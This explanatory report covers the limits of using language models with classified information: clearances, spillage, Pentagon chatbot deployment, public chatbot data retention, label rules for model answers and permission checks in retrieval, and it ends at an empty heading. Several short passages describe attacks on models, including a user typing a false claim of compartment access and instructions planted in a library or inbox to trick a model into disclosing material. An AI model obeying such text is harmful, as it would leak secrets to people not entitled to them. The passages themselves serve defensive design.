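# Limits of using AI for key decisions and classified information

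## Classified information, key decisions and over-reliance

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and many other organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate, summarise, draft and sort documents, and to recommend decisions. Some of the documents are secret and some of the decisions put lives at risk, which limits how far AI can safely be used. Software that processes a secret may store it, or show it to people who have no right to see it. The software may also make a mistake that the person checking its work fails to catch. People also reject good advice because a computer gave it, which can do as much harm as missing a mistake.

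### Classified information and who may see it

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted because its disclosure would harm national security. The United States grades it by the harm officials would expect from a leak: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The United Kingdom also has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, but the lowest covers nearly all routine government work.

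A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. It doesn't entitle anyone to read everything at that level. Under the need-to-know rule, a person may see a secret only if their work requires it, and whoever holds the document has to make that judgment. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies North Korean missiles isn't entitled to see a Top Secret file about an informant in Moscow. For the most sensitive material, agencies also set up compartments, named subsets of classified information open only to people the agency has specifically admitted. This limits how much a single spy or careless employee can give away.

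Much government information is unclassified but still needs protection. The United States calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI), a label that replaced older markings such as "for official use only". Military Times, in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), describes CUI as sensitive information that requires specific safeguards. Typical examples are personnel records and export-controlled technical drawings.

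Computer systems need approval just as people do, and an accredited system is one that officials have approved to hold information up to a stated level. The US military therefore runs separate networks, including NIPRNet for unclassified work and SIPRNet for material up to Secret. For cloud services, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) uses a scale of Impact Levels. IL5 is the highest approval for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). IL6 covers information up to Secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Breaking Defense calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). All of these levels are security standards. An IL5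 approval means that the department trusts a service to protect the data, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot's answers are correct.

Spillage is the transfer of information to a system that isn't approved to hold it. It can happen without any intent to leak. A clerk who retypes one paragraph of a Secret cable into an ordinary email has caused a spill, even if the only recipient has a Secret clearance, because copies are now on mail servers and in backups outside the protected network. Security staff then have to find and wipe every copy. Chatbots give people another way to cause a spill. When the Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, it put a green banner at the top of the page to remind users what they could and couldn't share, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. A banner helps, but users still decide what to paste.

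### How a language model handles a document

Most of these AI tools are large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. A language model is a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text.

Developers train a language model by giving it an enormous amount of text with the next word hidden. They compare its guess with the real word and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the next guess is slightly closer. After repeating this a vast number of times, they train it further on good answers and completed tasks. The result is a huge file of numbers that contains no documents as such, but some passages affect the weights so strongly that the model can reproduce them, which is called memorisation.

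When someone asks a trained model to summarise a report, the software around it assembles a prompt containing the question, the report's text, the operator's standing instructions and usually the conversation so far. Processing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself retains nothing after it answers, but the surrounding service may store the conversation. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists file uploads and persistent chat histories among GenAI.mil's features. A secret can therefore remain in the stored chat after the conversation ends, and it can also end up in the weights of a newer model if a provider later trains on stored chats.

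Users often don't have the right document to hand. Retrieval software turns their question into a search of stored documents, ranks passages by how closely they match, and copies the best few into the model's prompt so that it can answer from them. GenAI.mil does this with files that users supply. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has also been connecting the platform to data from GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The model receives only the retrieved passages, so its answer can match them and still be wrong, for example if the search missed a later amendment that cancelled a rule they describe.

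The model then writes its answer one piece at a time. If the pieces are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor also depends on the prompt. Suppose a smudge hides the date of a meeting in a scanned cable. After the words "the delegation arrived on", a plausible date is much more likely to follow than a remark about the smudge. Developers train models to flag such gaps, and a model with a search tool can look up the date. But the calculation itself only ranks wordings by their probability given the text, without checking them against what happened.

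That is why fluent output can be false, or "convincing but not always correct", as Vincent puts it. A human translator who is confused by a passage tends to leave signs, such as an awkward sentence or a query in the margin. A model's wrong sentences usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so a reviewer who judges by the quality of the prose will accept both.

### Key processes and over-reliance

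Whether a false sentence does harm depends on the job. A process is key if errors in it do serious harm, are hard to reverse or are hard to notice. Choosing the target of an air strike qualifies because errors can kill people. Releasing an old file to the public qualifies because nobody can take back a secret once newspapers have printed it. Translation qualifies when the reader doesn't know the source language and so can't check the English. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that one use of ChatGPT was filling in travel forms. That doesn't qualify, because the accounts office would send back a form with a wrong date and somebody would correct it.

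Errors that are hard to notice are easy to underrate, because even a low error rate makes some errors likely in a long document. For example, if a model got one sentence in a hundred wrong and the errors were independent, a 200-sentence translation would contain two errors on average, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A reviewer who checked ten sentences at random would find nothing wrong about nine times in ten.

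*AI and Expertise*, an essay written for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves. They therefore can't check an intelligence report firsthand. If the analyst hands some of the reading to a language model, the decision-maker is a step further from the evidence and may not know it.

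Over-reliance means depending on a machine's output too much, given how accurate the machine is at the task and how well its output can be checked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments since the 1990s. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

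Satellite navigation gives everyday examples of all of them. A driver who follows the app past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. Giving up on the app after one bad detour, and then sitting every evening in traffic it would have avoided, is algorithm aversion. Over-reliance depends on the place as much as on the driver, so heavy use alone doesn't show whether someone relies on the app too much. Following it without a second thought is reasonable in a city with good maps, but reckless in a desert with poor maps and nobody to ask.

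### How far deployment has gone

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. Staff need a military access card and a connection to the department's unclassified network to use it. ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31, 2026. Vincent reports that all of these models have Impact Level 5 (IL5) approval, so staff may use them for controlled unclassified information (CUI) but not for classified information.

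The platform has grown fast, though officials' figures need some care. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Both figures look doubtful. An earlier military chatbot, NIPRGPT, had drawn about 700,000 users before it closed at the end of 2025, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, by the Special Operations Association of America (SOAA). In May, CDO Magazine gave a total of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, which is about 44 prompts per person in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. Many of them joined late, so the regular users must have typed more. The 1.5 million were probably people who had tried the platform at least once. A later figure of more than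 2 million users in a single week, reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is stronger because it covers a fixed period. That is well over half of the department's 3 to 3.5 million personnel.

Head counts don't show how people use the tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports very different accounts from officials who spoke anonymously at a conference in September. One had told their team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn the skill. Another warned against overselling the tools, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This official also complained that GenAI.mil couldn't work inside an email inbox. Under-use and over-reliance can evidently exist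 in the same department. Requiring staff to run everything through AI is a sensible way to teach them to use it, but the rule doesn't distinguish routine paperwork, such as a travel form, from a threat assessment.

On May 1, 2026, the War Department's plans for AI came to include secret material on a large scale. Its press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its IL6 and IL7 networks. Some reports, such as *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Nik Martin, 2026), count seven companies because the first announcement that morning listed seven. The department added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense recorded, so the correct number is eight. Senator Warren's office also counts eight in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*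 (2026), and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, which explains how Grok comes under the agreements.

When news of the agreements broke, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts and others were still settling the details. The department gave no date for the models' arrival. The eight companies will not necessarily supply eight models, since Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. But language models had reached classified networks before May. Claude was already running there as part of Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses for command and control and for combining intelligence. CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, can process classified information on SIPRNet, according to SOAA.

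By September the new suppliers' models were in use. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude because of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and that the Maven part had moved months earlier. Vincent reported him saying that people working in Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Speed and popularity are useful, but they don't measure how often the answers are right.

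The CIA is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that nobody at the agency helped write it, which leaves open whether anyone reviewed it afterwards. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said they will help with basic tasks but won't do the analysts' thinking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has argued that it can't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. That is a fair argument against waiting for perfection, but it doesn't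 help in choosing which tasks to hand over first.

Senior US officials are pushing for more and faster use of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network" very soon, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also called data hoarding a national security risk, although the need-to-know principle requires people to withhold data from colleagues. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has since directed agencies to speed up adoption, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. In October the Pentagon launched a trial of AI for managing classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

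Most recently, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term marks no technical advance, but the change came with a loss of public information. The office's redesigned website listed only two of its officials in late November. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople declined to say who was directing the Maven programme.

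## What happens to sensitive text typed into a public AI tool

An employee whose organisation offers no approved chatbot, or only a poor one, can open a public one in seconds. Suppose a procurement officer at a federal agency needs to summarise a supplier's pricing proposal, marked as CUI, by noon. The officer pastes the proposal into a personal ChatGPT account. The agency hasn't approved that account to hold CUI, so the spill happens as soon as the officer submits the text. Where the text goes next depends on the provider, the type of account and a few settings the officer has probably never checked.

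### Sending and storing the text

The browser encrypts the proposal and sends it to OpenAI. Encryption stops an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network from reading it, but OpenAI's software has to decrypt the text before the model can summarise it. OpenAI also logs the sender's internet address, the time and the type of device, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). The address alone may show that the request came from a government office.

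OpenAI stores what users type on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. The chat stays in the officer's account until somebody deletes it, and a thief who gets the password can read it. Uploading the proposal as a file can create a second copy. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file saved separately to the account remains when the user deletes the chat, so the officer has to delete both.

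### Who at the provider can read it

OpenAI allows a limited number of its staff and contractors to open users' chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a customer, handle a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. The company logs all access and restricts it to people with a "need-to-know". Governments use the same phrase, but here OpenAI decides who needs to know, and its reviewers don't have to hold a security clearance.

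Google's reviewers, some of them contractors, read a sample of chats with Gemini to rate the answers and suggest better ones. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it. This protects someone who asked about a rash, but it does much less for a pricing proposal that contains the supplier's name. Google tells consumers not to enter confidential material that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

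### Training and deletion

OpenAI may train future models on a consumer's chats unless the user opts out. Google does so while its Keep Activity setting is on, and Anthropic does so if the user allows it. Opting out later has a limited effect. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that the company will stop using a person's old chats for future training, but that those chats remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

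Sending feedback can undermine a user's privacy settings. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats, including uploaded files. Staff may review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years and use it to improve its models. An officer who reports a wrong price in the summary of an uploaded proposal could therefore send the whole proposal to a reviewer.

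The consumer terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ most in what happens after a user deletes a chat:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Only if the user allows it |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Gone from storage within 30 days, with exceptions |
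| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days' storage, no training | 72 hours' storage, no training unless the user sends feedback | No training |
| Reasons for longer storage | Security or legal duties; chats already stripped of identity | Feedback; security or legal duties | Training data stripped of identity, up to five years; chats flagged for misuse, up to two years; feedback, five years |

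A temporary chat would have been a better choice for the procurement officer than an ordinary one, but it would still have been a spill because the provider receives the full text either way.

### Legal demands for the logs

A court can stop a provider from deleting users' chats. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most customers of the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. So were API customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

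OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but a month later the company said it was still holding some user data from April to September of that year. It promised not to turn that data over "at this time". The essay *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld a separate order to give the plaintiffs 20 million other conversations, with users' identities removed. Even without the account holder's name, a pasted document can still reveal where it came from.

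Police and other government bodies can also ask for chats. OpenAI's (2026) policy on such requests requires a warrant or equivalent before the company discloses what a user wrote, except in an emergency that risks death or serious injury. A subpoena is enough for other account data. The company notifies the user first unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Its privacy policy also lets it share data if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. Lawyers in civil cases can serve subpoenas too, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for them.

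Government requests for content are rising fast from a low base. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, when it disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. The chance that a police request will expose one particular proposal is still tiny, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. The copyright case affected far more people, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute.

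### Business and government accounts

If the officer's employer had bought a business account, the terms would be stricter. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Qualifying organisations can also set how long OpenAI keeps their data. An employer's administrators can open an employee's chats, so someone at the agency could find the proposal and delete it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days for customers who use Claude through its API.

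Zero data retention is the strongest of these arrangements, but a provider can change what it covers. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required that everything customers sent to its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even under zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a misuse alert, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

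Many customers couldn't accept even 30-day retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. In September Anthropic announced a replacement that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Eligible customers may use the models with zero retention until it is available, but the 30-day rule still applies to organisations that Anthropic hasn't notified of their eligibility. Buyers therefore need to check the terms for each model as well as each supplier.

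Even an Enterprise account that never trains on customers' data is an unapproved system for a government agency until officials accredit it. Agencies that want a chatbot for sensitive work either build one or negotiate their own terms with a provider. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built DHSChat and configured it to keep users' text inside federal networks. The Pentagon negotiated terms with providers for GenAI.mil, where staff may use commercial models for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Either kind of system may still store the officer's proposal, but the government knows where the copies are and can search for them.

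### The CISA case

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, defends US civilian government networks against hackers. In 2025 DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees because it was concerned that outside systems could keep or reuse sensitive information. Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director that May and soon asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the agency granted.

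On January 27, 2026, Politico, citing four DHS officials, reported that Gottumukkala had then uploaded government contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT. None of the documents were classified, but they were marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). Ensar Seker, the security chief of the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar, told ClearanceJobs that such documents can expose suppliers, prices and the systems an agency depends on.

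Security sensors detected the uploads and generated several automated warnings in the first week of August 2025 alone, one official said. Senior DHS officials then opened a review into whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken the department's rules. Gottumukkala went through the material with them, and the department's acting general counsel and chief information officer helped assess any harm. Gottumukkala also met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss how to handle such documents. Under DHS policy, penalties for exposing sensitive information range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance.

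CISA gave a different account of the dates. Its spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission "with DHS controls in place", that the use was "short-term and limited", and that the last use was in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that the mid-July date doesn't fit with warnings in August. The warnings may have lagged behind the uploads by a few weeks, or one of the accounts may be wrong. McCarthy's statement, as the press reported it, doesn't deny the uploads.

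The result of the review isn't publicly known. On February 5 Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala requesting the documents and the findings, and asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to remove the files. The last question matters because OpenAI was under court order to preserve consumer chats in July and August 2025. If Gottumukkala was using an ordinary consumer plan, pressing "delete" wouldn't have erased the documents.

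Three weeks after the letter, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. We can infer little about the review from this move, because Cybersecurity Dive listed the uploads as one of several controversies, along with a failed polygraph test and a long effort to remove the agency's chief information officer. The DHS official who confirmed the move also praised Gottumukkala's work.

### Does pasted text become "accessible to all"?

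The procurement officer's chat sits in one account, and other users can't open it. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general who runs the company Forward Edge-AI, told ClearanceJobs that information placed in commercial language models "becomes accessible to all", which is wrong if taken literally. For the model to reproduce the proposal for a stranger, OpenAI would have to include the chat in its training data, and the model would have to memorise the passage, which is unlikely for text that occurs only once. The stranger would also have to type a prompt that draws it out, and would need some way to tell that the prices were real and not invented.

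Ordinary software faults and users' own mistakes are more likely to expose a chat. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In 2025 search engines listed chats that users had shared through public links, and some of those users hadn't realised that strangers could find the chats. These leaks exposed a small fraction of all chats.

The officer's agency certainly loses control over the copies. It can't count them, find out who has opened them or confirm that they have been deleted. Seker made this point more carefully than Coffman, saying that nobody can fully verify what happens to the data after the upload. An agency that can't rule out a leak may have to act as though one had occurred, for instance by running the tender again in case a rival bidder has seen the prices. The company holding the copies is also an attractive target for foreign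 intelligence services, since one successful break-in could yield documents from many agencies.

Coffman also warns, more convincingly, that several CUI documents can together reveal enough to justify a Secret classification. Such documents accumulate in a busy employee's chat history.

### Why bans push use out of sight

In spring 2023, within about three weeks of Samsung's chip division allowing employees to use ChatGPT, Korean media reported three leaks. Two employees had pasted in confidential source code to fix or improve it, and a third had entered a transcript of an internal meeting to get minutes. Samsung limited the length of prompts and then, in May, banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices. Later that year it introduced its own language model, Gauss, for staff to use instead.

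Employees still regularly send confidential text to chatbots. Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring AI use, analysed about 22 million prompts that its customers' employees entered in 2025. It classed 2.6% of them as containing sensitive company data. About a sixth of those, or roughly one in 230 of all prompts, went through free personal accounts. At that rate, 500 employees who each sent ten prompts a day would send about 22 sensitive prompts through personal accounts daily. Harmonic has a commercial interest in a high figure, but its count probably misses some of the riskiest use, because monitoring software on a work computer can't record what an employee types into a private phone.

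That blind spot is the main problem with relying on a ban. Employees still have deadlines and know that a chatbot would help, so some will photograph the page or retype it at home. CISA found out about its acting director's uploads because its own sensors detected them. If Gottumukkala had used a personal phone on a home connection, the agency might never have known. A ban stops some people and is necessary for classified documents, but a fall in recorded use doesn't prove that staff have stopped.

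An approved chatbot gives staff an alternative to public ones. It also gives the employer logs to inspect, so a mistake leads to a clean-up and perhaps some training instead of staying hidden. But staff have to want to use it. DHS employees already had DHSChat when Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT, and the Pentagon official who worked much faster at home with Claude was describing the same temptation to use a public tool. An agency that wants to keep its documents off public chatbots has to make its own tool good enough that staff don't feel the rules slow them down much.

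## How AI on classified networks can break need-to-know

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so an analyst can ask a chatbot there about a secret without sending it to a company's consumer service. But not everyone on the network is allowed to know the same secrets. In May 2024 Microsoft opened an isolated AI model for US intelligence agencies, and up to 10,000 people with access to Top Secret material could in theory use it, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft’s Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*. Isolating the model keeps outsiders away, but it doesn't determine which of its users may learn, for example, an informant's name.

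James Purtilo, a computer scientist at the university, warned at the time that a shared model could carry information from one compartmented project to another. He assumed such models learn from users' prompts, but Microsoft had built this one to read files without learning from them. His worry still applies to the software around a model, which may store conversations, search a shared library or save text for later training.

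Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq specialist who could ask an all-knowing assistant for the real names of an agency's informants in Asia. He told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that if every analyst had such an assistant, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The example is sound, although Raymond profits from this concern because he now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for secure AI systems.

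### The Bell-LaPadula rules

The US military faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share computers. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the Air Force, defined a security compromise as access by someone who lacks either the right clearance or the need-to-know. Bell and LaPadula wanted a mathematical guarantee that this couldn't happen inside the machine, rather than just a low probability that it would.

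The rules that bear their names give every document and every running program a label, made up of a level and a set of compartments. One label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states the rules in this form, where λ means "the label of":

- No reading up: a program s may read a document o only if λ(s) dominates λ(o).
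- No writing down: a program s may write to a document o only if λ(o) dominates λ(s).

A program running at Secret obviously shouldn't read a Top Secret file. It also shouldn't write to a file at a lower level, for a less obvious reason that Sandhu illustrates with a text editor. Tom lets Dick read a secret file but wants to keep it from Harry, who has no clearance. Dick would never betray Tom, but he uses an editor that Harry wrote, and the editor quietly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. The ban on writing to a lower level prevents this, because an editor running at Secret can't create an unclassified file.

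The ban applies to programs, not people. An officer who knows secrets may still write an unclassified memo and is trusted to keep them out of it. The officer writes it while logged in at the unclassified level, where the text editor can't open secret files.

Any word in a language model's prompt can influence any word in its answer, and nobody can reliably establish from the model's weights that a particular sentence drew only on the unclassified parts of the prompt. Sandhu advises assuming that, when nobody knows exactly what a program does, information flows wherever it could. An answer should therefore carry the restrictions of everything the model read to produce it.

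### The label on an answer

Two labels combine by taking the higher level and all of the compartments. If L is a level and C a set of compartments, then:

(L₁, C₁) ⊕ (L₂, C₂) = (the higher of L₁ and L₂, C₁ ∪ C₂)

Suppose a naval analyst asks when a foreign frigate will sail. The software finds an intercepted message with the planned date, which is Secret and belongs to compartment A. It also finds an informant's report that repairs are running late, which is Top Secret and belongs to compartment B. The model answers that the frigate will probably sail a week behind schedule. The label on this one sentence is:

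(Secret, {A}) ⊕ (Top Secret, {B}) = (Top Secret, {A, B})

Only someone with a Top Secret clearance and admission to both compartments may read it:

| Reader's access | Intercept (Secret, A) | Informant's report (Top Secret, B) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret, B only | No | Yes | No |
| Secret, A only | Yes | No | No |
| Top Secret, neither | No | No | No |

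The rule is deliberately cautious. An analyst admitted only to B isn't allowed to see the answer, even if every word of it comes from the informant's report. A person with both accesses can check the answer and approve a version for wider release, but the model can't lower the label by itself. The combined label can also be too low, since harmless facts sometimes reveal a secret when combined.

Answers tend to get higher classification labels as a conversation goes on. If the software adds a Top Secret passage to a chat in the morning, that passage is usually still in the prompt in the afternoon, so even an answer about how to spell "Sevastopol" is then formally Top Secret. Starting a new chat for each task avoids much of this.

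Wide searches can also produce answers that hardly anyone is allowed to read. Sandhu describes a military system with four levels and eight compartments, which allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels. The military used only 21 of them, because people rarely needed to combine most of the compartments. An AI tool that searched all eight for every question would soon combine material from compartments that few people can access together.

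Researchers have begun to build these rules into AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a label is a list of authorised readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dmitri may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive text based on both.

*SPA* (2026) extends labels to an agent's decisions. An agent might, for example, send a routine unclassified email only if a secret file mentions a certain ship. A recipient who knows this rule learns that the file mentions the ship when the email arrives, whatever the email says. The decision to send it therefore has to inherit the file's label.

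### Where retrieval has to check permissions

The companies that German interviewed mostly avoid training models on secret documents. They run a commercial model on secure servers and store the documents in separate libraries. When an Iraq analyst asks a question, the software searches the Iraq library and gives the model the relevant passages for that answer only. The model can't reveal secrets about China because neither that library nor its training data contains them. This works if the software checks permissions at each stage.

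Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a search find text with a similar meaning. Every passage needs a copy of its document's label. If an official later removes a reader's access to a document, the software has to update every passage from that document, and the reader can still see any passage it misses.

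The store of embeddings is itself secret, because attackers can turn embeddings back into readable text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, describes such attacks. Some search indexes mark an entry as deleted but keep its data, so an attacker who reaches the index can still recover text from it until somebody rebuilds the index. An agency cleaning up a spill in such an index therefore has to rebuild it after deleting the entry.

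The software should get an analyst's clearance and compartments from the login system, never from the chat. Otherwise anyone could gain access by typing "I have been admitted to compartment B". *Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts a fixed gate between the assistant and the documents. The gate applies a policy written by an accountable official and never reads the request.

The search is the most important place to check access rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three designs, using the example of an insurance officer who may see one customer's claim but not another's. The software can store access rules with each passage and apply them during the search. It can keep restricted documents in separate stores, which gives the strongest protection but requires duplicating documents that several groups need. Or it can search everything and then discard what the officer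 may not see. This is the easiest design to build, but the forbidden text has already left the store, and only one filter keeps it from reaching the model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own. Late filtering can also give worse answers. If the user isn't allowed to see any of the five best matches, the filter removes them all and the model receives nothing, even when the sixth match was open to the user and would have answered the question.

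It is still worth checking permissions again just before the passages enter the prompt, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends, because a permission may have changed after indexing. Each check should apply a fixed rule. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to enforce permissions and reached only 85% accuracy on synthetic data. Newer models would surely do better, but there is little reason to let any model guess whether a person belongs to a compartment when a database lookup can settle it.

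The software also needs to check the permissions of everyone who will receive its answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. If the software checks only Alice's permissions, the draft may include something Bob isn't entitled to know, and Alice may not notice before she sends it. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the software should retrieve only text that both of them may read. Anyone who can add text to a library or an inbox may also plant instructions that trick a model into disclosing other material, which is another reason to keep unauthorised text out of the prompt.

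Finally, the stored chat needs the same label as the answer. According to German, many secure systems erase questions and answers at the end of a session. That prevents later leaks from the chat history but destroys the record an investigator would want after a suspected breach. A log protected at the same level as the answer would prevent those leaks and preserve the record.

Even with all of these checks, a filter depends on accurate labels. *Permit* (2026) points out that a model may still infer restricted information from permitted passages, and that misclassified documents pass through the filter. If a clerk marks a Top Secret report as Secret, every later check will rely on the wrong label.

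### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, showed how a labelling rule can fail without users noticing. Copilot uses an organisation's emails and documents to answer questions. Administrators can set a rule to stop it processing anything labelled "Confidential".

On January 21 customers reported that Copilot's chat was summarising emails despite their labels. In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by February 10, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Emails in the inbox weren't affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent replies presumably include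 the emails they answer.

Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This is plausible because the users had written the emails themselves. The company also conceded to Fox News that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience".

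Its reply addresses who may read an email, but the customers' rule governed which emails the AI could process. An employee who asks for a summary of the week's work could receive confidential details in a new, unlabeled paragraph and paste it into a message to a supplier. On a classified network, that would be a spill if the recipient's system wasn't approved for the material. The case also shows that a rule should be tested in every folder. Office365ITPros notes that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder would have been an easy test.

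The rule would also cause trouble in a secret agency when working normally. The Office365ITPros article describes a test that involved sending a labelled email about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and, once the fix had arrived, asking Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. That is helpful in an ordinary office, but if a project's existence is secret, the refusal reveals it. Someone outside the compartment should get the same answer as if the project didn't exist. The surest way to do this is to keep the email out of the search.

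### Training a model on secrets

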